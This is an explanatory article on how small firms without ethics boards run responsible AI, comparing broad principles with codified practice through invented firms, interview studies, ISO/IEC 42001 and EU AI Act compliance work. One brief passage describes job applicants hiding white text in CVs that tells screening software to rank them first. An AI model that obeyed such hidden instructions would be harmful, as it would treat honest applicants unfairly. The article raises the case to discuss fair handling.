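# Principle-based and codified responsible AI practice in firms without formal oversight bodies

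## Principles, written rules and oversight bodies

Responsible AI is the effort to build and use artificial intelligence so that it is fair, safe, private, explainable and accountable to the people it affects. Some large companies assign part of this work to an ethics board, a review committee or a governance department. Most firms are small and have no such body. Their staff settle questions about AI as they come up, some using a few broad principles and others using written rules.

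Suppose a twelve-person firm sells booking software to dental practices. A support worker wants to paste a customer's complaint into another company's chatbot and have it draft the reply. Is she allowed to do this?

Suppose the firm's only guidance is a principle that everyone knows: treat customers' information as carefully as you would want others to treat yours. The worker has to decide what that requires. She might consider what the message contains, whether the chatbot's provider will keep it, and whether the customer would mind. She asks the founder, deletes the customer's name and pastes in the rest. A colleague with the same principle but less time might paste the whole message, and another might refuse to use the chatbot at all.

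Now suppose the firm has a written rule that staff may paste customer messages only into the two tools on an approved list, after removing names, contact details and anything about health. The office manager checks a sample of chats every quarter. The worker can find her answer on the list in a minute, and her colleagues would find the same one. The rule helps less in cases its writer did not foresee. If the firm's email program gains an assistant that reads every incoming message, the rule doesn't settle whether that is allowed, because nobody is pasting anything. The principle still covers the new assistant, provided someone thinks to apply it.

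### Two ways of guiding decisions

Principle-based practice guides decisions by broad aims, such as "be fair to applicants", which staff interpret case by case. Codified practice guides them by written rules, procedures and records that set out who does what, when, and how someone checks it. Firms fall at many points between the two. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) point out in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* that internal policies range from voluntary suggestions to exact instructions with set consequences for breaking them.

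*Responsible AI* (2026) reports that governments, industry bodies and universities have published more than 160 sets of principles, which converge on five ideas: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, justice, and "explicability", which roughly means that people can understand a system and hold someone to account for it. A twelve-person firm could quickly adopt all five and still not know how to handle a complaint email.

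An oversight body is a standing group, such as an ethics board or review committee, with authority to question, change or stop AI projects. A firm can write detailed procedures without one, and in theory a board could work from only a page of values. The invented firms below show the four combinations of broad principles or detailed procedures, with or without an oversight body.

| | No oversight body | Oversight body |
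|---|---|---|
| **Principle-based practice** | A twelve-person software firm whose staff ask themselves, and each other, whether a customer would object | A charity whose ethics panel judges each AI project against a one-page statement of values |
| **Codified practice** | A thirty-person recruitment agency with a list of approved tools, a written checking procedure and a named person who signs off | A bank whose risk committee must approve every model under a written procedure |

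The 17 people whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed fall roughly into three of these four cells. Eight worked in organisations with both a review board and a written policy, procedure or protocol, five in organisations with written material but no board, and four in organisations with neither. Nobody reported a board without a written policy, and interviewees described such policies as an important precursor to a board. The lack of a board is therefore a poor indicator of whether a firm has rules, since five of the nine interviewees without a board had something in writing.

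Written principles without procedures belong with principle-based practice, because staff must still interpret them, although some studies call a firm's practice "codified" once its principles are written down. A support worker has to decide what "We protect our customers' privacy" requires whether or not the principle is in writing. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes the same problem in large organisations, where group-wide charters serve mainly as reference points rather than enforceable rules, and local teams interpret them differently depending on their field, region and project stage. The interview counts above also fail to separate principles from procedures, since they put policies, procedures and protocols in a single category, and two interviewees described their policies as informal and not binding.

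### Five jobs of an oversight body

Hadley and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of what these bodies do. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed technical staff in companies, government, universities and nonprofits about algorithm review boards, their term for internal committees that review the algorithms an organisation builds or uses. They did not observe any boards directly. They also sought out people likely to take part in responsible AI, so finding eight boards among 17 interviewees does not show how common boards are. The study is more informative about what a board consists of and how it makes decisions.

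A body of this kind has five jobs:

- It interprets the principles. Someone has to decide what "fair" or "safe" demands of a particular system, and the boards brought in privacy officers, clinicians, biostatisticians and security and legal staff to do it. Some used scores or minimum thresholds. Three interviewees said that riskier projects got a tougher review.
- It approves or stops projects. Five of the eight boards could do this; the other three could only advise. Among the five, two worked by consensus, one needed a unanimous vote, one a majority, and in one the co-chairs decided. A low-risk model at a financial firm might pass almost at once and a complex one in two weeks to a month. One health organisation could take more than a year over a tool that worked inside electronic health records.
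- It keeps records. Boards logged the tools they had registered, the reviews they had carried out and the findings that teams had left unresolved past the due date. With such a log, someone can establish a year later who approved what.
- It hears dissent. One organisation had developers present every algorithm at a session open to its other data scientists, which at least gave colleagues a chance to object. The interviews offer little on whether an objection from a junior employee ever changed a decision.
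- It answers to outsiders. This was the weakest area. One government board included people from industry and nonprofits, and the government interviewees described publishing their protocols. Elsewhere, AI policies were generally available only to staff.

A firm without a body has to do these jobs another way or leave them undone. The obvious substitute is one person with the power to decide. Four of the interviewees had such a person, three of them alongside a board, and they valued the speed and clear line of responsibility. The drawbacks they listed were narrow knowledge, overwork, conflicts of interest, the influence of one personality, a lack of differing opinions, and disruption when the person leaves. Most of these drawbacks apply to a founder who makes the decisions. In the twelve-person firm, the person who rules on the chatbot probably also sets the support team's targets and pays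 for the extra hours if staff write every reply by hand.

It is unclear whether organisations without a board should set one up. Seven of the nine interviewees from such organisations thought a board was a promising idea for their own, and the only one who rejected it cited the organisation's small size. The most common difficulty, described by 13 of all 17 interviewees, was tension between responsible AI and profit. A few doubted that formal governance could pay for itself in small and medium-sized organisations that were unlikely to earn much from AI.

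### Documents, conduct and results

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns that responsible AI without ownership and resources can come to depend on individual goodwill or turn into "performative documentation". It also recognises that small startups face constraints of their own.

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between the practices set out in a firm's documents and what its staff do. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, "Institutionalized Organizations", on why organisations with very different work adopt such similar departments, plans and procedures. Meyer and Rowan argued that clients, funders and regulators come to regard certain structures as the mark of a proper organisation. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy, and with it resources, even if they don't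 help with the work or sometimes hinder it. The organisation can then keep the structure for outsiders to see, let staff work as the job requires, and avoid inspecting closely how well the two match. Meyer and Rowan did not think this took bad faith. People inside mostly assume that their colleagues are doing the job properly.

This could happen with AI if a hospital group asks the booking-software firm for its AI policy before signing a contract. The founder might find a template, change the company name and send it. The hospital group would file it, and the support team, who have never seen it, would go on pasting. A page of principles can serve the same purpose as a borrowed procedure. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, reports scholars' warnings that companies can substitute vague signals, such as an ethics statement, for substantive accountability.

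In a small firm, a founder who sits near the support team can hear how they answer customers, which should make a gap between principles and practice hard to miss. But a firm of twelve people is unlikely to employ anyone whose job is to look for such gaps.

A firm can assess its AI policy with process measures or outcome measures. A process measure records whether a step was done, such as how many chats an office manager sampled or how many staff read the rule. An outcome measure records whether harm, error or unfairness changed, such as how many customers' health details reached an outside provider this year compared with last. A firm can complete every step without improving the outcome. Management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, are concerned with process, since a certificate covers how a firm runs things and not the quality of any one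 product.

Even organisations with boards mostly measure process. Four of the health and finance interviewees in the study by Hadley and colleagues said that their organisations tracked measures such as reviews, approvals, registered tools and completed monitoring checks, but none could say what number would count as success. One health board came closer to measuring outcomes by counting problems caught before release. One finance board relied on the absence of public failures, which may be informative at a bank because journalists and regulators watch it, but at a twelve-person firm could simply mean that nobody was looking.

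### How many small firms have an AI policy

Surveys of AI policies mix developers, which build AI systems, with deployers, which use them in their own business. The booking-software firm is a deployer when it uses another company's chatbot to answer its mail. It also becomes a developer if it adds a feature that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The distinction is less clear when a firm builds its product on a model bought from a larger company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* notes that accountability becomes more diffuse as firms assemble systems from other companies' models, data and services.

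Most small firms seem to use AI without developing it. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 6% of businesses that used AI said they used data to develop, train or improve AI or automated decision-making systems, compared with 2% among sole traders. The true share of developers may be somewhat higher, because some respondents may have counted only formal model training.

The same survey has the most useful figures on policies. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned it, and the polling company Ipsos questioned 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. The results are official statistics, weighted to represent UK businesses by size and sector. The 1,870 businesses that used AI said whether they had a policy on it.

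| Size of business | AI users with a formal, written AI policy |
|---|---|
| Sole traders | 3% |
| Micro (up to 9 employees) | 8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 17% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 22% |
| Large (250 or more) | 56% |

Another 12% of AI-using businesses had an informal policy or guidance, and that share did not vary with size. For a firm of twelve people, then, the chance of having any AI policy at all is roughly three in ten. Across all sizes it is 17%, of which only 5% is formal, because sole traders and micro businesses so heavily outnumber everyone else. (The survey's executive summary gives 17% as the share with *no* policy. The detailed results show the reverse.)

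Of the businesses with a policy of either kind, 62% said it covered AI access to the firm's data and files, which is more or less the support worker's question. These businesses make up about one in ten of those using AI.

A "formal, written policy" might be only a page of principles, so some small firms counted in the table may have no working rules. Other firms might have answered no because their AI rules are inside their data protection policy. This undercount is smaller, so the table probably overstates how many small firms have codified their practice.

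Formal policies varied by sector as well as size. In finance and insurance, 20% of AI users had one, against 4% in professional, scientific and technical services, which include lawyers and accountants with plenty of confidential client material. A formal policy was also more common among businesses that knew of AI regulatory guidance and understood it (30%) than among those unaware of any (1%). The guidance may have prompted the policies, but firms already writing a policy may just as well have looked for guidance. Large businesses were also the most likely to understand the guidance, so size may partly explain the link.

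Figures from other countries are similar. In late 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized enterprises in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom. Such enterprises normally have up to 249 employees, while the British figures count only firms with fewer than 50 as small. Even so, the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* reports that a third or fewer of those using generative AI were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal issues.

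## How a principle becomes a decision

A small firm that wants a set of AI principles can borrow one, because companies, governments, universities and campaign groups have issued many since 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 sets in their 2019 review, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. Mittelstadt (2019) started from that count in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* and warned that so much agreement might achieve little.

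Many of the best-known principles came from large companies. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) identified 24 companies with substantial in-house AI expertise that had committed to such principles. Nineteen had published their own wording, and all 19 promised fairness or an absence of bias. De Laat cautioned that the terms left ample room for interpretation, so everything depended on how the companies applied them. He judged that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mostly by building software tools and releasing them for others to use.

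Suppose an eight-person firm sells employers software that scores and ranks CVs. The founder, who used to work in recruitment, has adopted one principle: be fair to applicants. A logistics company provides a quarter of the firm's income. The software, trained on that company's past hiring, gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history.

The principle makes a difference here only if someone notices that the gaps raise a question of fairness. Someone then has to decide what fairness requires, weigh it against the firm's other aims, have the authority to change the product, and find out afterwards whether the change worked.

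### From noticing to learning

The programmer who maintains the scoring may see "months since last job" only as a useful predictor. Including it brings the scores closer to the customer's past choices, which is how the team measures success. As a result, parents returning to work rank lower, although nobody at the firm decided that they should. They are unlikely to complain, since most don't know the software exists.

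Some of the best evidence on noticing comes from a very different field, the fight against human trafficking. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, build or govern AI systems meant to combat it. The interviewees came from police work, business, research and organisations that support survivors, and each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose the field because almost everyone in it shares a moral purpose, so a lack of concern could not easily explain why people acted differently.

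What the interviewees noticed depended heavily on their work. One, who searched public records for signs of trafficking, had almost nothing to say when asked whether the indicators might lead to racial profiling: "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Another had developed a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. That chatbot has no user accounts, does not collect internet addresses and has a button for leaving quickly. Both interviewees wanted to help victims. The CV firm could have the same trouble if its programmer thinks about prediction and only the founder has ever met a rejected applicant. (The study relies on what people said about their work, and small firms were not its subject.)

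If someone does notice the gaps, the firm has to decide what "fair" means. Suppose 200 people apply for a driving job, half of them with a gap in their work history. Of the 100 without a gap, 40 could do the job well, compared with 20 of the 100 with a gap, partly because some of the others have let their certificates lapse. If the software shortlists only those 60 people, every capable applicant gets through, but people with a gap are half as likely to be shortlisted. If it shortlists 30 from each group instead, the groups have equal chances, but ten capable people lose their places to ten who can't yet do the job.

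In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) write that a thoughtful engineer would handle this by picking a plausible measure of fairness, knowing that the measures conflict, then applying it and explaining the choice openly. They add that this would still leave most of the social questions about discrimination unaddressed. Mittelstadt explains this by calling fairness an "essentially contested concept", one whose meaning people can sincerely and reasonably dispute. Everyone at the CV firm could agree to be fair to applicants but mean different things by it, and not realize this until they see the two shortlists.

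The example also depends on knowing which 60 people could do the job. In practice the firm would probably estimate this from the logistics company's past hires, and if the company's managers disliked career gaps, the fairness test would reflect that bias. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that such choices about what data can represent have ethical consequences, even though staff often treat them as purely technical.

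The logistics company also has other aims. It believes that people with gaps leave sooner, and it wants the next version by Friday. "Be fair to applicants" doesn't specify how much income the company should give up for fairness, and Mittelstadt points out that there is no accepted ranking of principles for settling such conflicts. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who worked on software for checking supply chains, said that "we still need to drive revenue first". But a team building a screening tool for workers decided against collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team judged the risk to workers too high.

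Someone must be able to act on a principle. In large companies, responsibility is often split among so many people that nobody takes it. Schiff and colleagues describe engineers who expect managers or social responsibility staff to deal with wider harms, while the ethicists whom the company brings in may have no real say. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* reports that few companies with published principles define who is responsible for applying them day to day. An eight-person firm should find this easier, because the programmer can ask the founder directly. But if the founder says no, the programmer has nobody else to ask, and pressing the point means arguing with their employer.

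Other companies also hold some of the authority. The employer chooses how many people to interview, and the firm may have bought the language model that reads the CVs from a larger company. This makes it easy for each company to treat ethics as another's responsibility. A technology developer in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study held that whoever applied a tool was responsible for its ethics. The CV firm could likewise say that employers make the hiring decisions, while employers could say that they relied on the firm's ranking.

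If the founder agrees and the programmer removes the gap from the scoring, the software may be barely any fairer, since an old certificate or an early graduation date can reveal much the same thing. To find out whether it is fairer, the firm would need to know how many applicants with gaps now reach an interview and how they do there. The employer has that information, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of defining measures of success among five reasons why guidelines fail to affect practice.

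A firm can also learn too narrow a lesson. *The Narrowing of Values*, from the University of Helsinki, accepts that a principle must narrow when people act on it, since nobody can do everything it might require, and asks how easily outsiders' complaints can reopen the question of what it means. At the CV firm, "fair" may after a year mean only "ignores career gaps". If an applicant then complains that the software misreads foreign degrees, staff may treat the complaint as an ordinary bug rather than a question of fairness.

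### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt argues that these steps depend on the conditions surrounding a principle. Published AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have considerably influenced doctors. But he says medicine also has shared aims, long-standing professional norms, proven methods for applying principles, and legal accountability. AI development lacks all four, so he doubts that similar principles will have similar effects. He was writing about the industry in general, and his argument applies unevenly to small firms.

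Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. People who build AI for a company owe their main duty to its owners. In a small firm the owner may be the founder, who is free to give up some profit for the sake of applicants if the firm can survive it. Eight people can also agree on a purpose more easily than eight thousand. But employers, not applicants, still pay for the software, and nobody has the applicant as a client. In a firm run on principles alone, people's vital interests largely depend on developers' personal convictions, which Mittelstadt considers unacceptable.

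Do-Ngoc and Carmel's findings suggest that shared aims would not be enough to settle a decision. Their interviewees agreed that trafficking was wrong but disagreed sharply about privacy. One thought strict data protection hindered efforts to find victims. Another, who also worked with law enforcement, thought limits on identifying individuals were justified even though they made investigations less effective.

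Medicine has also had a long time to develop its professional standards. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847, and the profession and its regulators rewrote their standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. People who build AI come from many disciplines, and Mittelstadt finds the codes of the main computing associations short and theoretical by comparison. At the CV firm, for example, the founder learned what good recruitment looks like from recruiters and the programmer learned to code elsewhere, so they share few standards beyond those they work out together.

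The contrast is weaker for deployers. A dentist or solicitor who starts using a chatbot already has a professional duty of confidentiality, backed by past cases and training. That may be one reason so few British professional firms have a formal AI policy, although neglect would also explain it.

Mittelstadt points out that doctors work from hospital policies and precedents, which ethics committees and professional bodies have tested and revised over many years, and rarely decide cases by consulting high-level principles. Getting from a principle to a requirement takes several steps, and each needs its own justification. The CV firm might go from "be fair to applicants" to "a career gap should not count against anyone by itself", and then to "changing the dates on a CV should not change its score". Someone could accept the principle but reject either of the later steps, for example because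 recent practice matters for a lorry driver.

In a small firm, one programmer might take all of these steps in an afternoon, with nobody else examining the reasoning. Ready-made methods are not much help. Schiff and colleagues cite a review that found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI, and they think the number makes it hard for people to choose. Precedents may suit a small firm better. Mittelstadt recommends building standards from real cases, and a team that remembers how it handled career gaps can use that decision as a starting point for the foreign degrees.

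The last contrast is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. A programmer generally needs no licence, and a computing association can at most expel a member, who can carry on working. Mittelstadt made an exception for data protection law, and governments have since passed AI laws, some of which cover hiring. Losing one customer, which a large firm can absorb, might also close a small one. But the logistics company will leave over slow software or poor candidates, and it has little reason to leave over the treatment of people it never meets.

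### Principles that change in use

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, did fieldwork in three startups that had AI in their portfolios and were actively working on their principles and practices. They found that principles and practices were integrated, that work did not proceed in a line from one to the other, and that the firms' values changed with time and circumstances. They think it is misleading to describe a gap that toolkits and guidelines bridge, because this implies that principles and practices are separate and fixed, and that work is linear. Much of this discussion also assumes that a firm starts with a principle and then has to put it into practice.

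*Integrating ethics into early-stage tech development* (Ruster, 2024) probably describes the same fieldwork. Between 2021 and 2023, Ruster worked with three early-stage startups and one organisation that supports startups, and took part in more than 25 workshops. Participants developed a way of reviewing algorithms, a tool for bringing out unstated values and a process for writing pledges. Some also used generative AI to check their product and coding work against their values.

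This account fits the CV firm better than the bridge metaphor does. Before career gaps came up, the founder may have taken "fair" to mean that men and women should have equal chances. Afterwards it also covered people returning from illness. The team found out what they thought was fair by having to decide a case, rather than by translating a finished principle into code.

It is less clear how far the finding extends. All three startups were working on their principles, and in the 2024 account Ruster took part in the work as well as observing it. The fieldwork doesn't rule out decoupling, the ordinary gap between principles and practice, in a firm that posted principles on its website and forgot about them. Changing principles also carry a risk, because if the meaning of "fair" can shift whenever practice does, a firm will always count as having been fair. The CV firm would need some record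 of what it meant by "fair" in March to tell in September whether it had learned something or compromised.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also reject the idea of a single gap, and agree with Ruster and Davis that principles and practices shape each other, but they are more specific about what goes wrong. A concern can go unnoticed, lose out to other priorities, run into a lack of authority or money, pass to somebody else, or enter the product in a narrower form that later lapses. These failures need different remedies. Ethics training might help a programmer who never thought about career gaps, but it would not help one who raised them and lost the argument.

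The study found three conditions that helped people act on a concern. The first was spare time and money. The team that rejected the photographs worked in a research institute and credited its "luxury of time", which few small firms have. The second was experience of more than one kind of work, or regular contact with the people affected, so a founder who used to be a recruiter is an asset. The third was a clear mandate and an organisation that would keep the work going. A founder has the mandate, but one interviewee described tools that lapsed after staff left, and a firm of eight is vulnerable to that. The study drew on 14 interviews across varied organisations, so it can suggest what to look for but not how common each problem is.

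Do-Ngoc and Carmel doubt that a checklist alone could handle decisions this fluid, but they want teams to document their assumptions, trade-offs and rejected options, partly because some of the most important choices can't be seen in the finished product. Nobody inspecting the workers' screening tool, for example, could tell that its designers had once considered photographs. Such notes are a light form of codified practice. A team in Ruster's doctoral research also combined principles with codified practice. According to ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2026), this data science team was working with a framework based on human dignity, and gave the framework a wiki page and entries in its task-tracking software.

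### What principles do well

Principles are most useful when something new happens. Suppose applicants start sending chatbot-polished CVs, and a few hide a line of white text telling the screening software to rank them first. A rule about career gaps doesn't help with either, but "be fair to applicants" at least gives the team a place to start. They can reason that rewarding the hidden text would be unfair to everyone who didn't try it, and that marking down every polished CV might be unfair to people writing in their second language.

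Principles also leave room for judgement. Mittelstadt criticises vague principles but grants that, at best, their vagueness lets people work out what a particular setting requires. A three-year employment gap probably matters more for a job that depends on a current certificate than for a warehouse job, and a principle lets staff treat the two differently without waiting for someone to amend a rule. This helps only if staff have good judgement and the time to use it.

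Principles take little effort to adopt. The CV firm could copy a page of them in an hour, whereas someone has to write, test and update a rule. That work makes most sense when the same case keeps coming back. Working out principles that a firm intends to follow can take much longer than copying them. ANU School of Cybernetics reports that one startup of three or four people, working with Ruster, spent about 18 months settling its pledges because its members did not want to commit to anything they had no idea how to carry out.

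## How codified practice works, with a ten-person company as the example

Codified practice splits a decision about AI into steps and assigns each one to someone. The thirty-person recruitment agency from the earlier table already does part of this. A fuller version has seven parts, most of which depend on the output of another part.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems | What staff say they use, invoices, new features in existing software | An entry for each system: its purpose, supplier, data and the people it affects |
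| Risk rating | The entry, and the firm's written criteria | A level, such as low or high, with a reason |
| Named owner | The rating, and who has the time and knowledge | One person who can approve or pause the system and who answers for it |
| Required checks | The rating, and a set of checks for each level | A pass, a refusal or conditions of use |
| Record | Test results, decisions and reasons | A dated file that a colleague could follow |
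| Incident procedure | A complaint, error or near miss | A correction, a message to the people affected, and a cause |
| Periodic review | Records, incidents, changes in tools or law | Changes to any of the other parts |

Suppose a consultant at the agency wants software that records interviews with candidates and writes them up. The office manager adds it to the list and notes that it sends candidates' voices to an outside supplier. Under the agency's criteria, anything that handles recordings or influences who gets a job is high risk. The operations manager becomes the tool's owner and does the checks required for high-risk tools, which are reading the supplier's storage terms, arranging for candidates' permission and comparing ten write-ups with the recordings. Two of the write-ups leave out answers from candidates with strong accents. The operations manager allows the tool on condition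 that consultants correct every write-up before a client sees it, and files the decision with the ten comparisons.

In June a candidate complains that a client received the wrong notice period. Following the incident procedure, staff correct the write-up, tell the client and look for the cause. They find that an update had made the software email write-ups to clients automatically. Because the condition was on file, the agency can see that the consultant never had a chance to follow it. At the September review the agency adds a check of the settings after every update.

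A tool that isn't on the list gets no rating, owner or checks. Ordinary software often gains AI features through updates, as the email program did at the booking-software firm, so the list can go out of date even if the firm buys nothing new. It also helps to note whether the firm is the developer or the deployer of each system. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), warns that a firm can take on a developer's duties under EU law just by putting its own name on a bought-in model.

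Most of the judgement goes into the rating. Someone had to decide that recordings belong in the high group, and someone will have to decide whether a tool that only reformats CVs "influences who gets a job". The agency does much of this interpreting when it writes the criteria, rather than case by case as the CV-ranking firm did with its principle. It still has to interpret the criteria when a tool doesn't clearly fit them.

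### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A firm can take these parts from ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which ISO describes as the first international standard for AI management systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. The standard applies to organisations of any size that build, provide or use AI, and its definition of an organisation includes a sole trader.

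Top management has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide the resources. The firm sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then assesses its risks by a method that should give "consistent, valid and comparable results". It must separately assess what each system could do to individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse, because a minor problem for the firm can be a serious one for someone else. For example, a wrong notice period would be slightly embarrassing for the agency, but the candidate could lose a job over it.

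Next the firm chooses its controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38, including logs of what a system does in use, records of where its data came from, a way for people to report concerns, and a division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. The firm may leave out controls if it justifies this in a document called a statement of applicability. Managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The firm must then monitor how the system performs, audit itself at planned intervals, hold a management review and correct anything that falls short, keeping evidence at each stage.

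Parts of the standard are awkward for a small firm. Internal audits must be impartial, but in a company of ten the person who wrote the procedures may be the only one who understands them. The firm can bring in an outside auditor. The guidance on reporting concerns calls for confidential or anonymous options, but anonymity is hard to keep among ten people. The standard is flexible in other respects. The amount of documentation can vary with an organisation's size and the complexity of its processes, and the definitions allow for small organisations with no governing body separate from their top management. A firm can therefore meet the standard without an ethics board.

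Independent certification bodies issue the certificates. One of them, DQS, describes a two-stage audit, then a certificate, then periodic surveillance for as long as the firm stays certified. Since July 2025 these bodies have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which according to ISO (2025) sets out the competence and rigour they need.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy for a CV-ranking tool and no maximum gap between groups of applicants. Each firm chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified agencies could reach opposite decisions about the same tool and both keep their certificates.

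The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It covers similar ground under four headings:

- Govern: set policies, roles and training, and keep an inventory of AI systems.
- Map: establish what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, and decide whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure: test the system for qualities such as reliability, safety, privacy and fairness, and keep track of them in use.
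- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them, respond to incidents and, if necessary, switch the system off.

Under these headings, NIST lists more specific results for an organisation to aim at and mostly leaves the method open. Both frameworks are voluntary. A firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to satisfy an auditor on all the main clauses. The NIST framework has no certificate, and a firm can use as much or as little of it as it finds useful.

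### From legal text to tickets

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes codified practice in a small company in unusual detail. The company is a startup that makes AI products to support training and work in industrial settings, with about ten people in development and related roles. It is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. None of its products is "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, but its leaders decided to prepare in case a future product was. Jarvers was both one of the two researchers and the company's AI governance officer.

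Certification had not made AI governance part of the developers' work. Before the study, governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely looked at. This is surprising in a certified company, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires staff to be aware of the AI policy and of their own contribution to the management system. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos explain this by noting that the Act, unlike the standard, sets requirements for each AI system, such as what it must log and what its documentation must contain. They call the gap between company policy and developers' daily work the "last mile" of AI governance, after the delivery industry's term for the final stretch to each address, which is disproportionately difficult.

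The certificate also would not be enough to show compliance with the Act's high-risk rules, because the EU had not recognised ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) for that purpose at the time of the study. The European standards body CEN approved the standard's text unchanged as a European Standard in March 2026, but recognition under the Act is a separate step.

The researchers first selected the provisions of the law that mattered most to developers (Articles 9 to 15, 50 and 72 and Annex IV), setting aside duties that fell mainly on company leaders or outside assessors. They turned these provisions into 14 requirements under six headings: technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, and human oversight and monitoring. Legal scholars had helped Jarvers with ambiguous passages in earlier work. The researchers then adapted the requirements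 to the company's products in two meetings with its chief technology officer (CTO).

In November 2025, eight staff (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) worked through the list in 90 minutes, the most time the leadership felt the company could spare. Jarvers fitted the workshop into a two-day strategy meeting that remote developers were already coming to headquarters to attend. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took independent notes. After a short presentation, the staff split into three groups with two headings each. For every requirement, they wrote down what the company already did, what the product or the team needed, and what the company could do next. Everyone then placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each until they agreed on its position.

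Afterwards the researchers turned the ideas into actions and agreed a 12-month plan with the CTO. The actions became tickets in Jira, the project tracker the developers already used, so setting up a log went into the same queue as fixing a bug. A ticket normally has an assigned person, a status and a history, so the company could get an owner and a record for each action without creating new forms.

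### Logging, disclosure and documentation

The developers' reactions to the 14 requirements followed three patterns, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tracked one example of each for eight weeks.

In the first pattern, a requirement matched something the team already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The developers wanted logs because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. They installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a language model's inputs and outputs, along with the time and cost of each request. The installation took two developers 32 person-hours over two working days. A technical problem held them up on the first day, and the CTO allowed only one more day because a delivery to a customer was due. The tool soon proved useful, and one of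 the AI engineers said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened."

The new logs still fell short of the law in one respect. For certain high-risk systems, the Act requires a record of the individuals who verified the results, but the company's logs identified only the customer organisation. Identifying individuals would mean changing how users log in, and might conflict with their privacy. The developers kept logs to find bugs and did not need names for that.

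In the second pattern, the company already met the requirement. It had to tell users they were dealing with an AI system unless this was obvious, and its chatbot had a name like a famous chatbot's, a familiar AI icon and an opening message that warned of mistakes. Checking this and writing it up took about two hours, and the product didn't change. The company also already met the requirement for human oversight, as the developers had designed the product so that users would feel they were creating something together with the AI, and it took no actions on its own. In both cases the company judged its own compliance. The audit checked what was on the screen, but not whether users noticed or understood it.

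In the third pattern, staff saw the requirements for technical documentation, risk management and data governance as paperwork. For the documentation, the governance officer interviewed three developers and worked with them on diagrams of the software at three levels of detail, which took about eight hours. The developers called the benefit beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping the diagrams up to date. The work might also be wasted, because the EU had promised small companies a simplified form that had still not appeared about twenty months after the Act became law. The team struggled to see what the data governance rules required of it, because the company builds on other firms' models and trains none of its own.

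The developers look for risks whenever they debug, test or review code, and a formal risk management process that an auditor could follow seemed rigid and unrelated to this work. But the company already had a formal process, which it needed for its ISO certificate, and one of the actions from the workshop was to tell the team about it.

The positions on the chart were consistent with these reactions.

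| Position on the chart | Requirements placed in or near it |
|---|---|
| High impact, low effort ("quick wins") | Transparency; human oversight and monitoring |
| High impact, high effort ("big projects") | Performance evaluation, including logging |
| Low impact, high effort ("money pit") | Technical documentation; data governance; risk management |

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think the popularity of a requirement depended on who benefited from it. Staff gave high marks for impact to requirements that helped users or developers, and low marks to those that mainly helped auditors and regulators. Hours alone do not explain the difference, since the unpopular diagrams took a quarter of the time that the popular logging tool did, although the diagrams were only a first step towards full documentation. The researchers expect requirements that mainly help auditors and regulators to get superficial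 treatment unless staff can see how they improve the product.

This is plausible, but developers' view of impact is not a reliable guide to what protects people. Documentation that lets outsiders check a system is most valuable when its developers are wrong about the system, which they are badly placed to notice. Some people affected by a system, such as rejected applicants in the case of the CV-ranking firm, are neither users nor developers. If that firm's staff ranked requirements in the same way, they might put a log for fixing customers' problems near the top and a formal assessment of risks to applicants near the bottom. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight of self-interested organisations needs evidence, even if collecting it does not improve the product.

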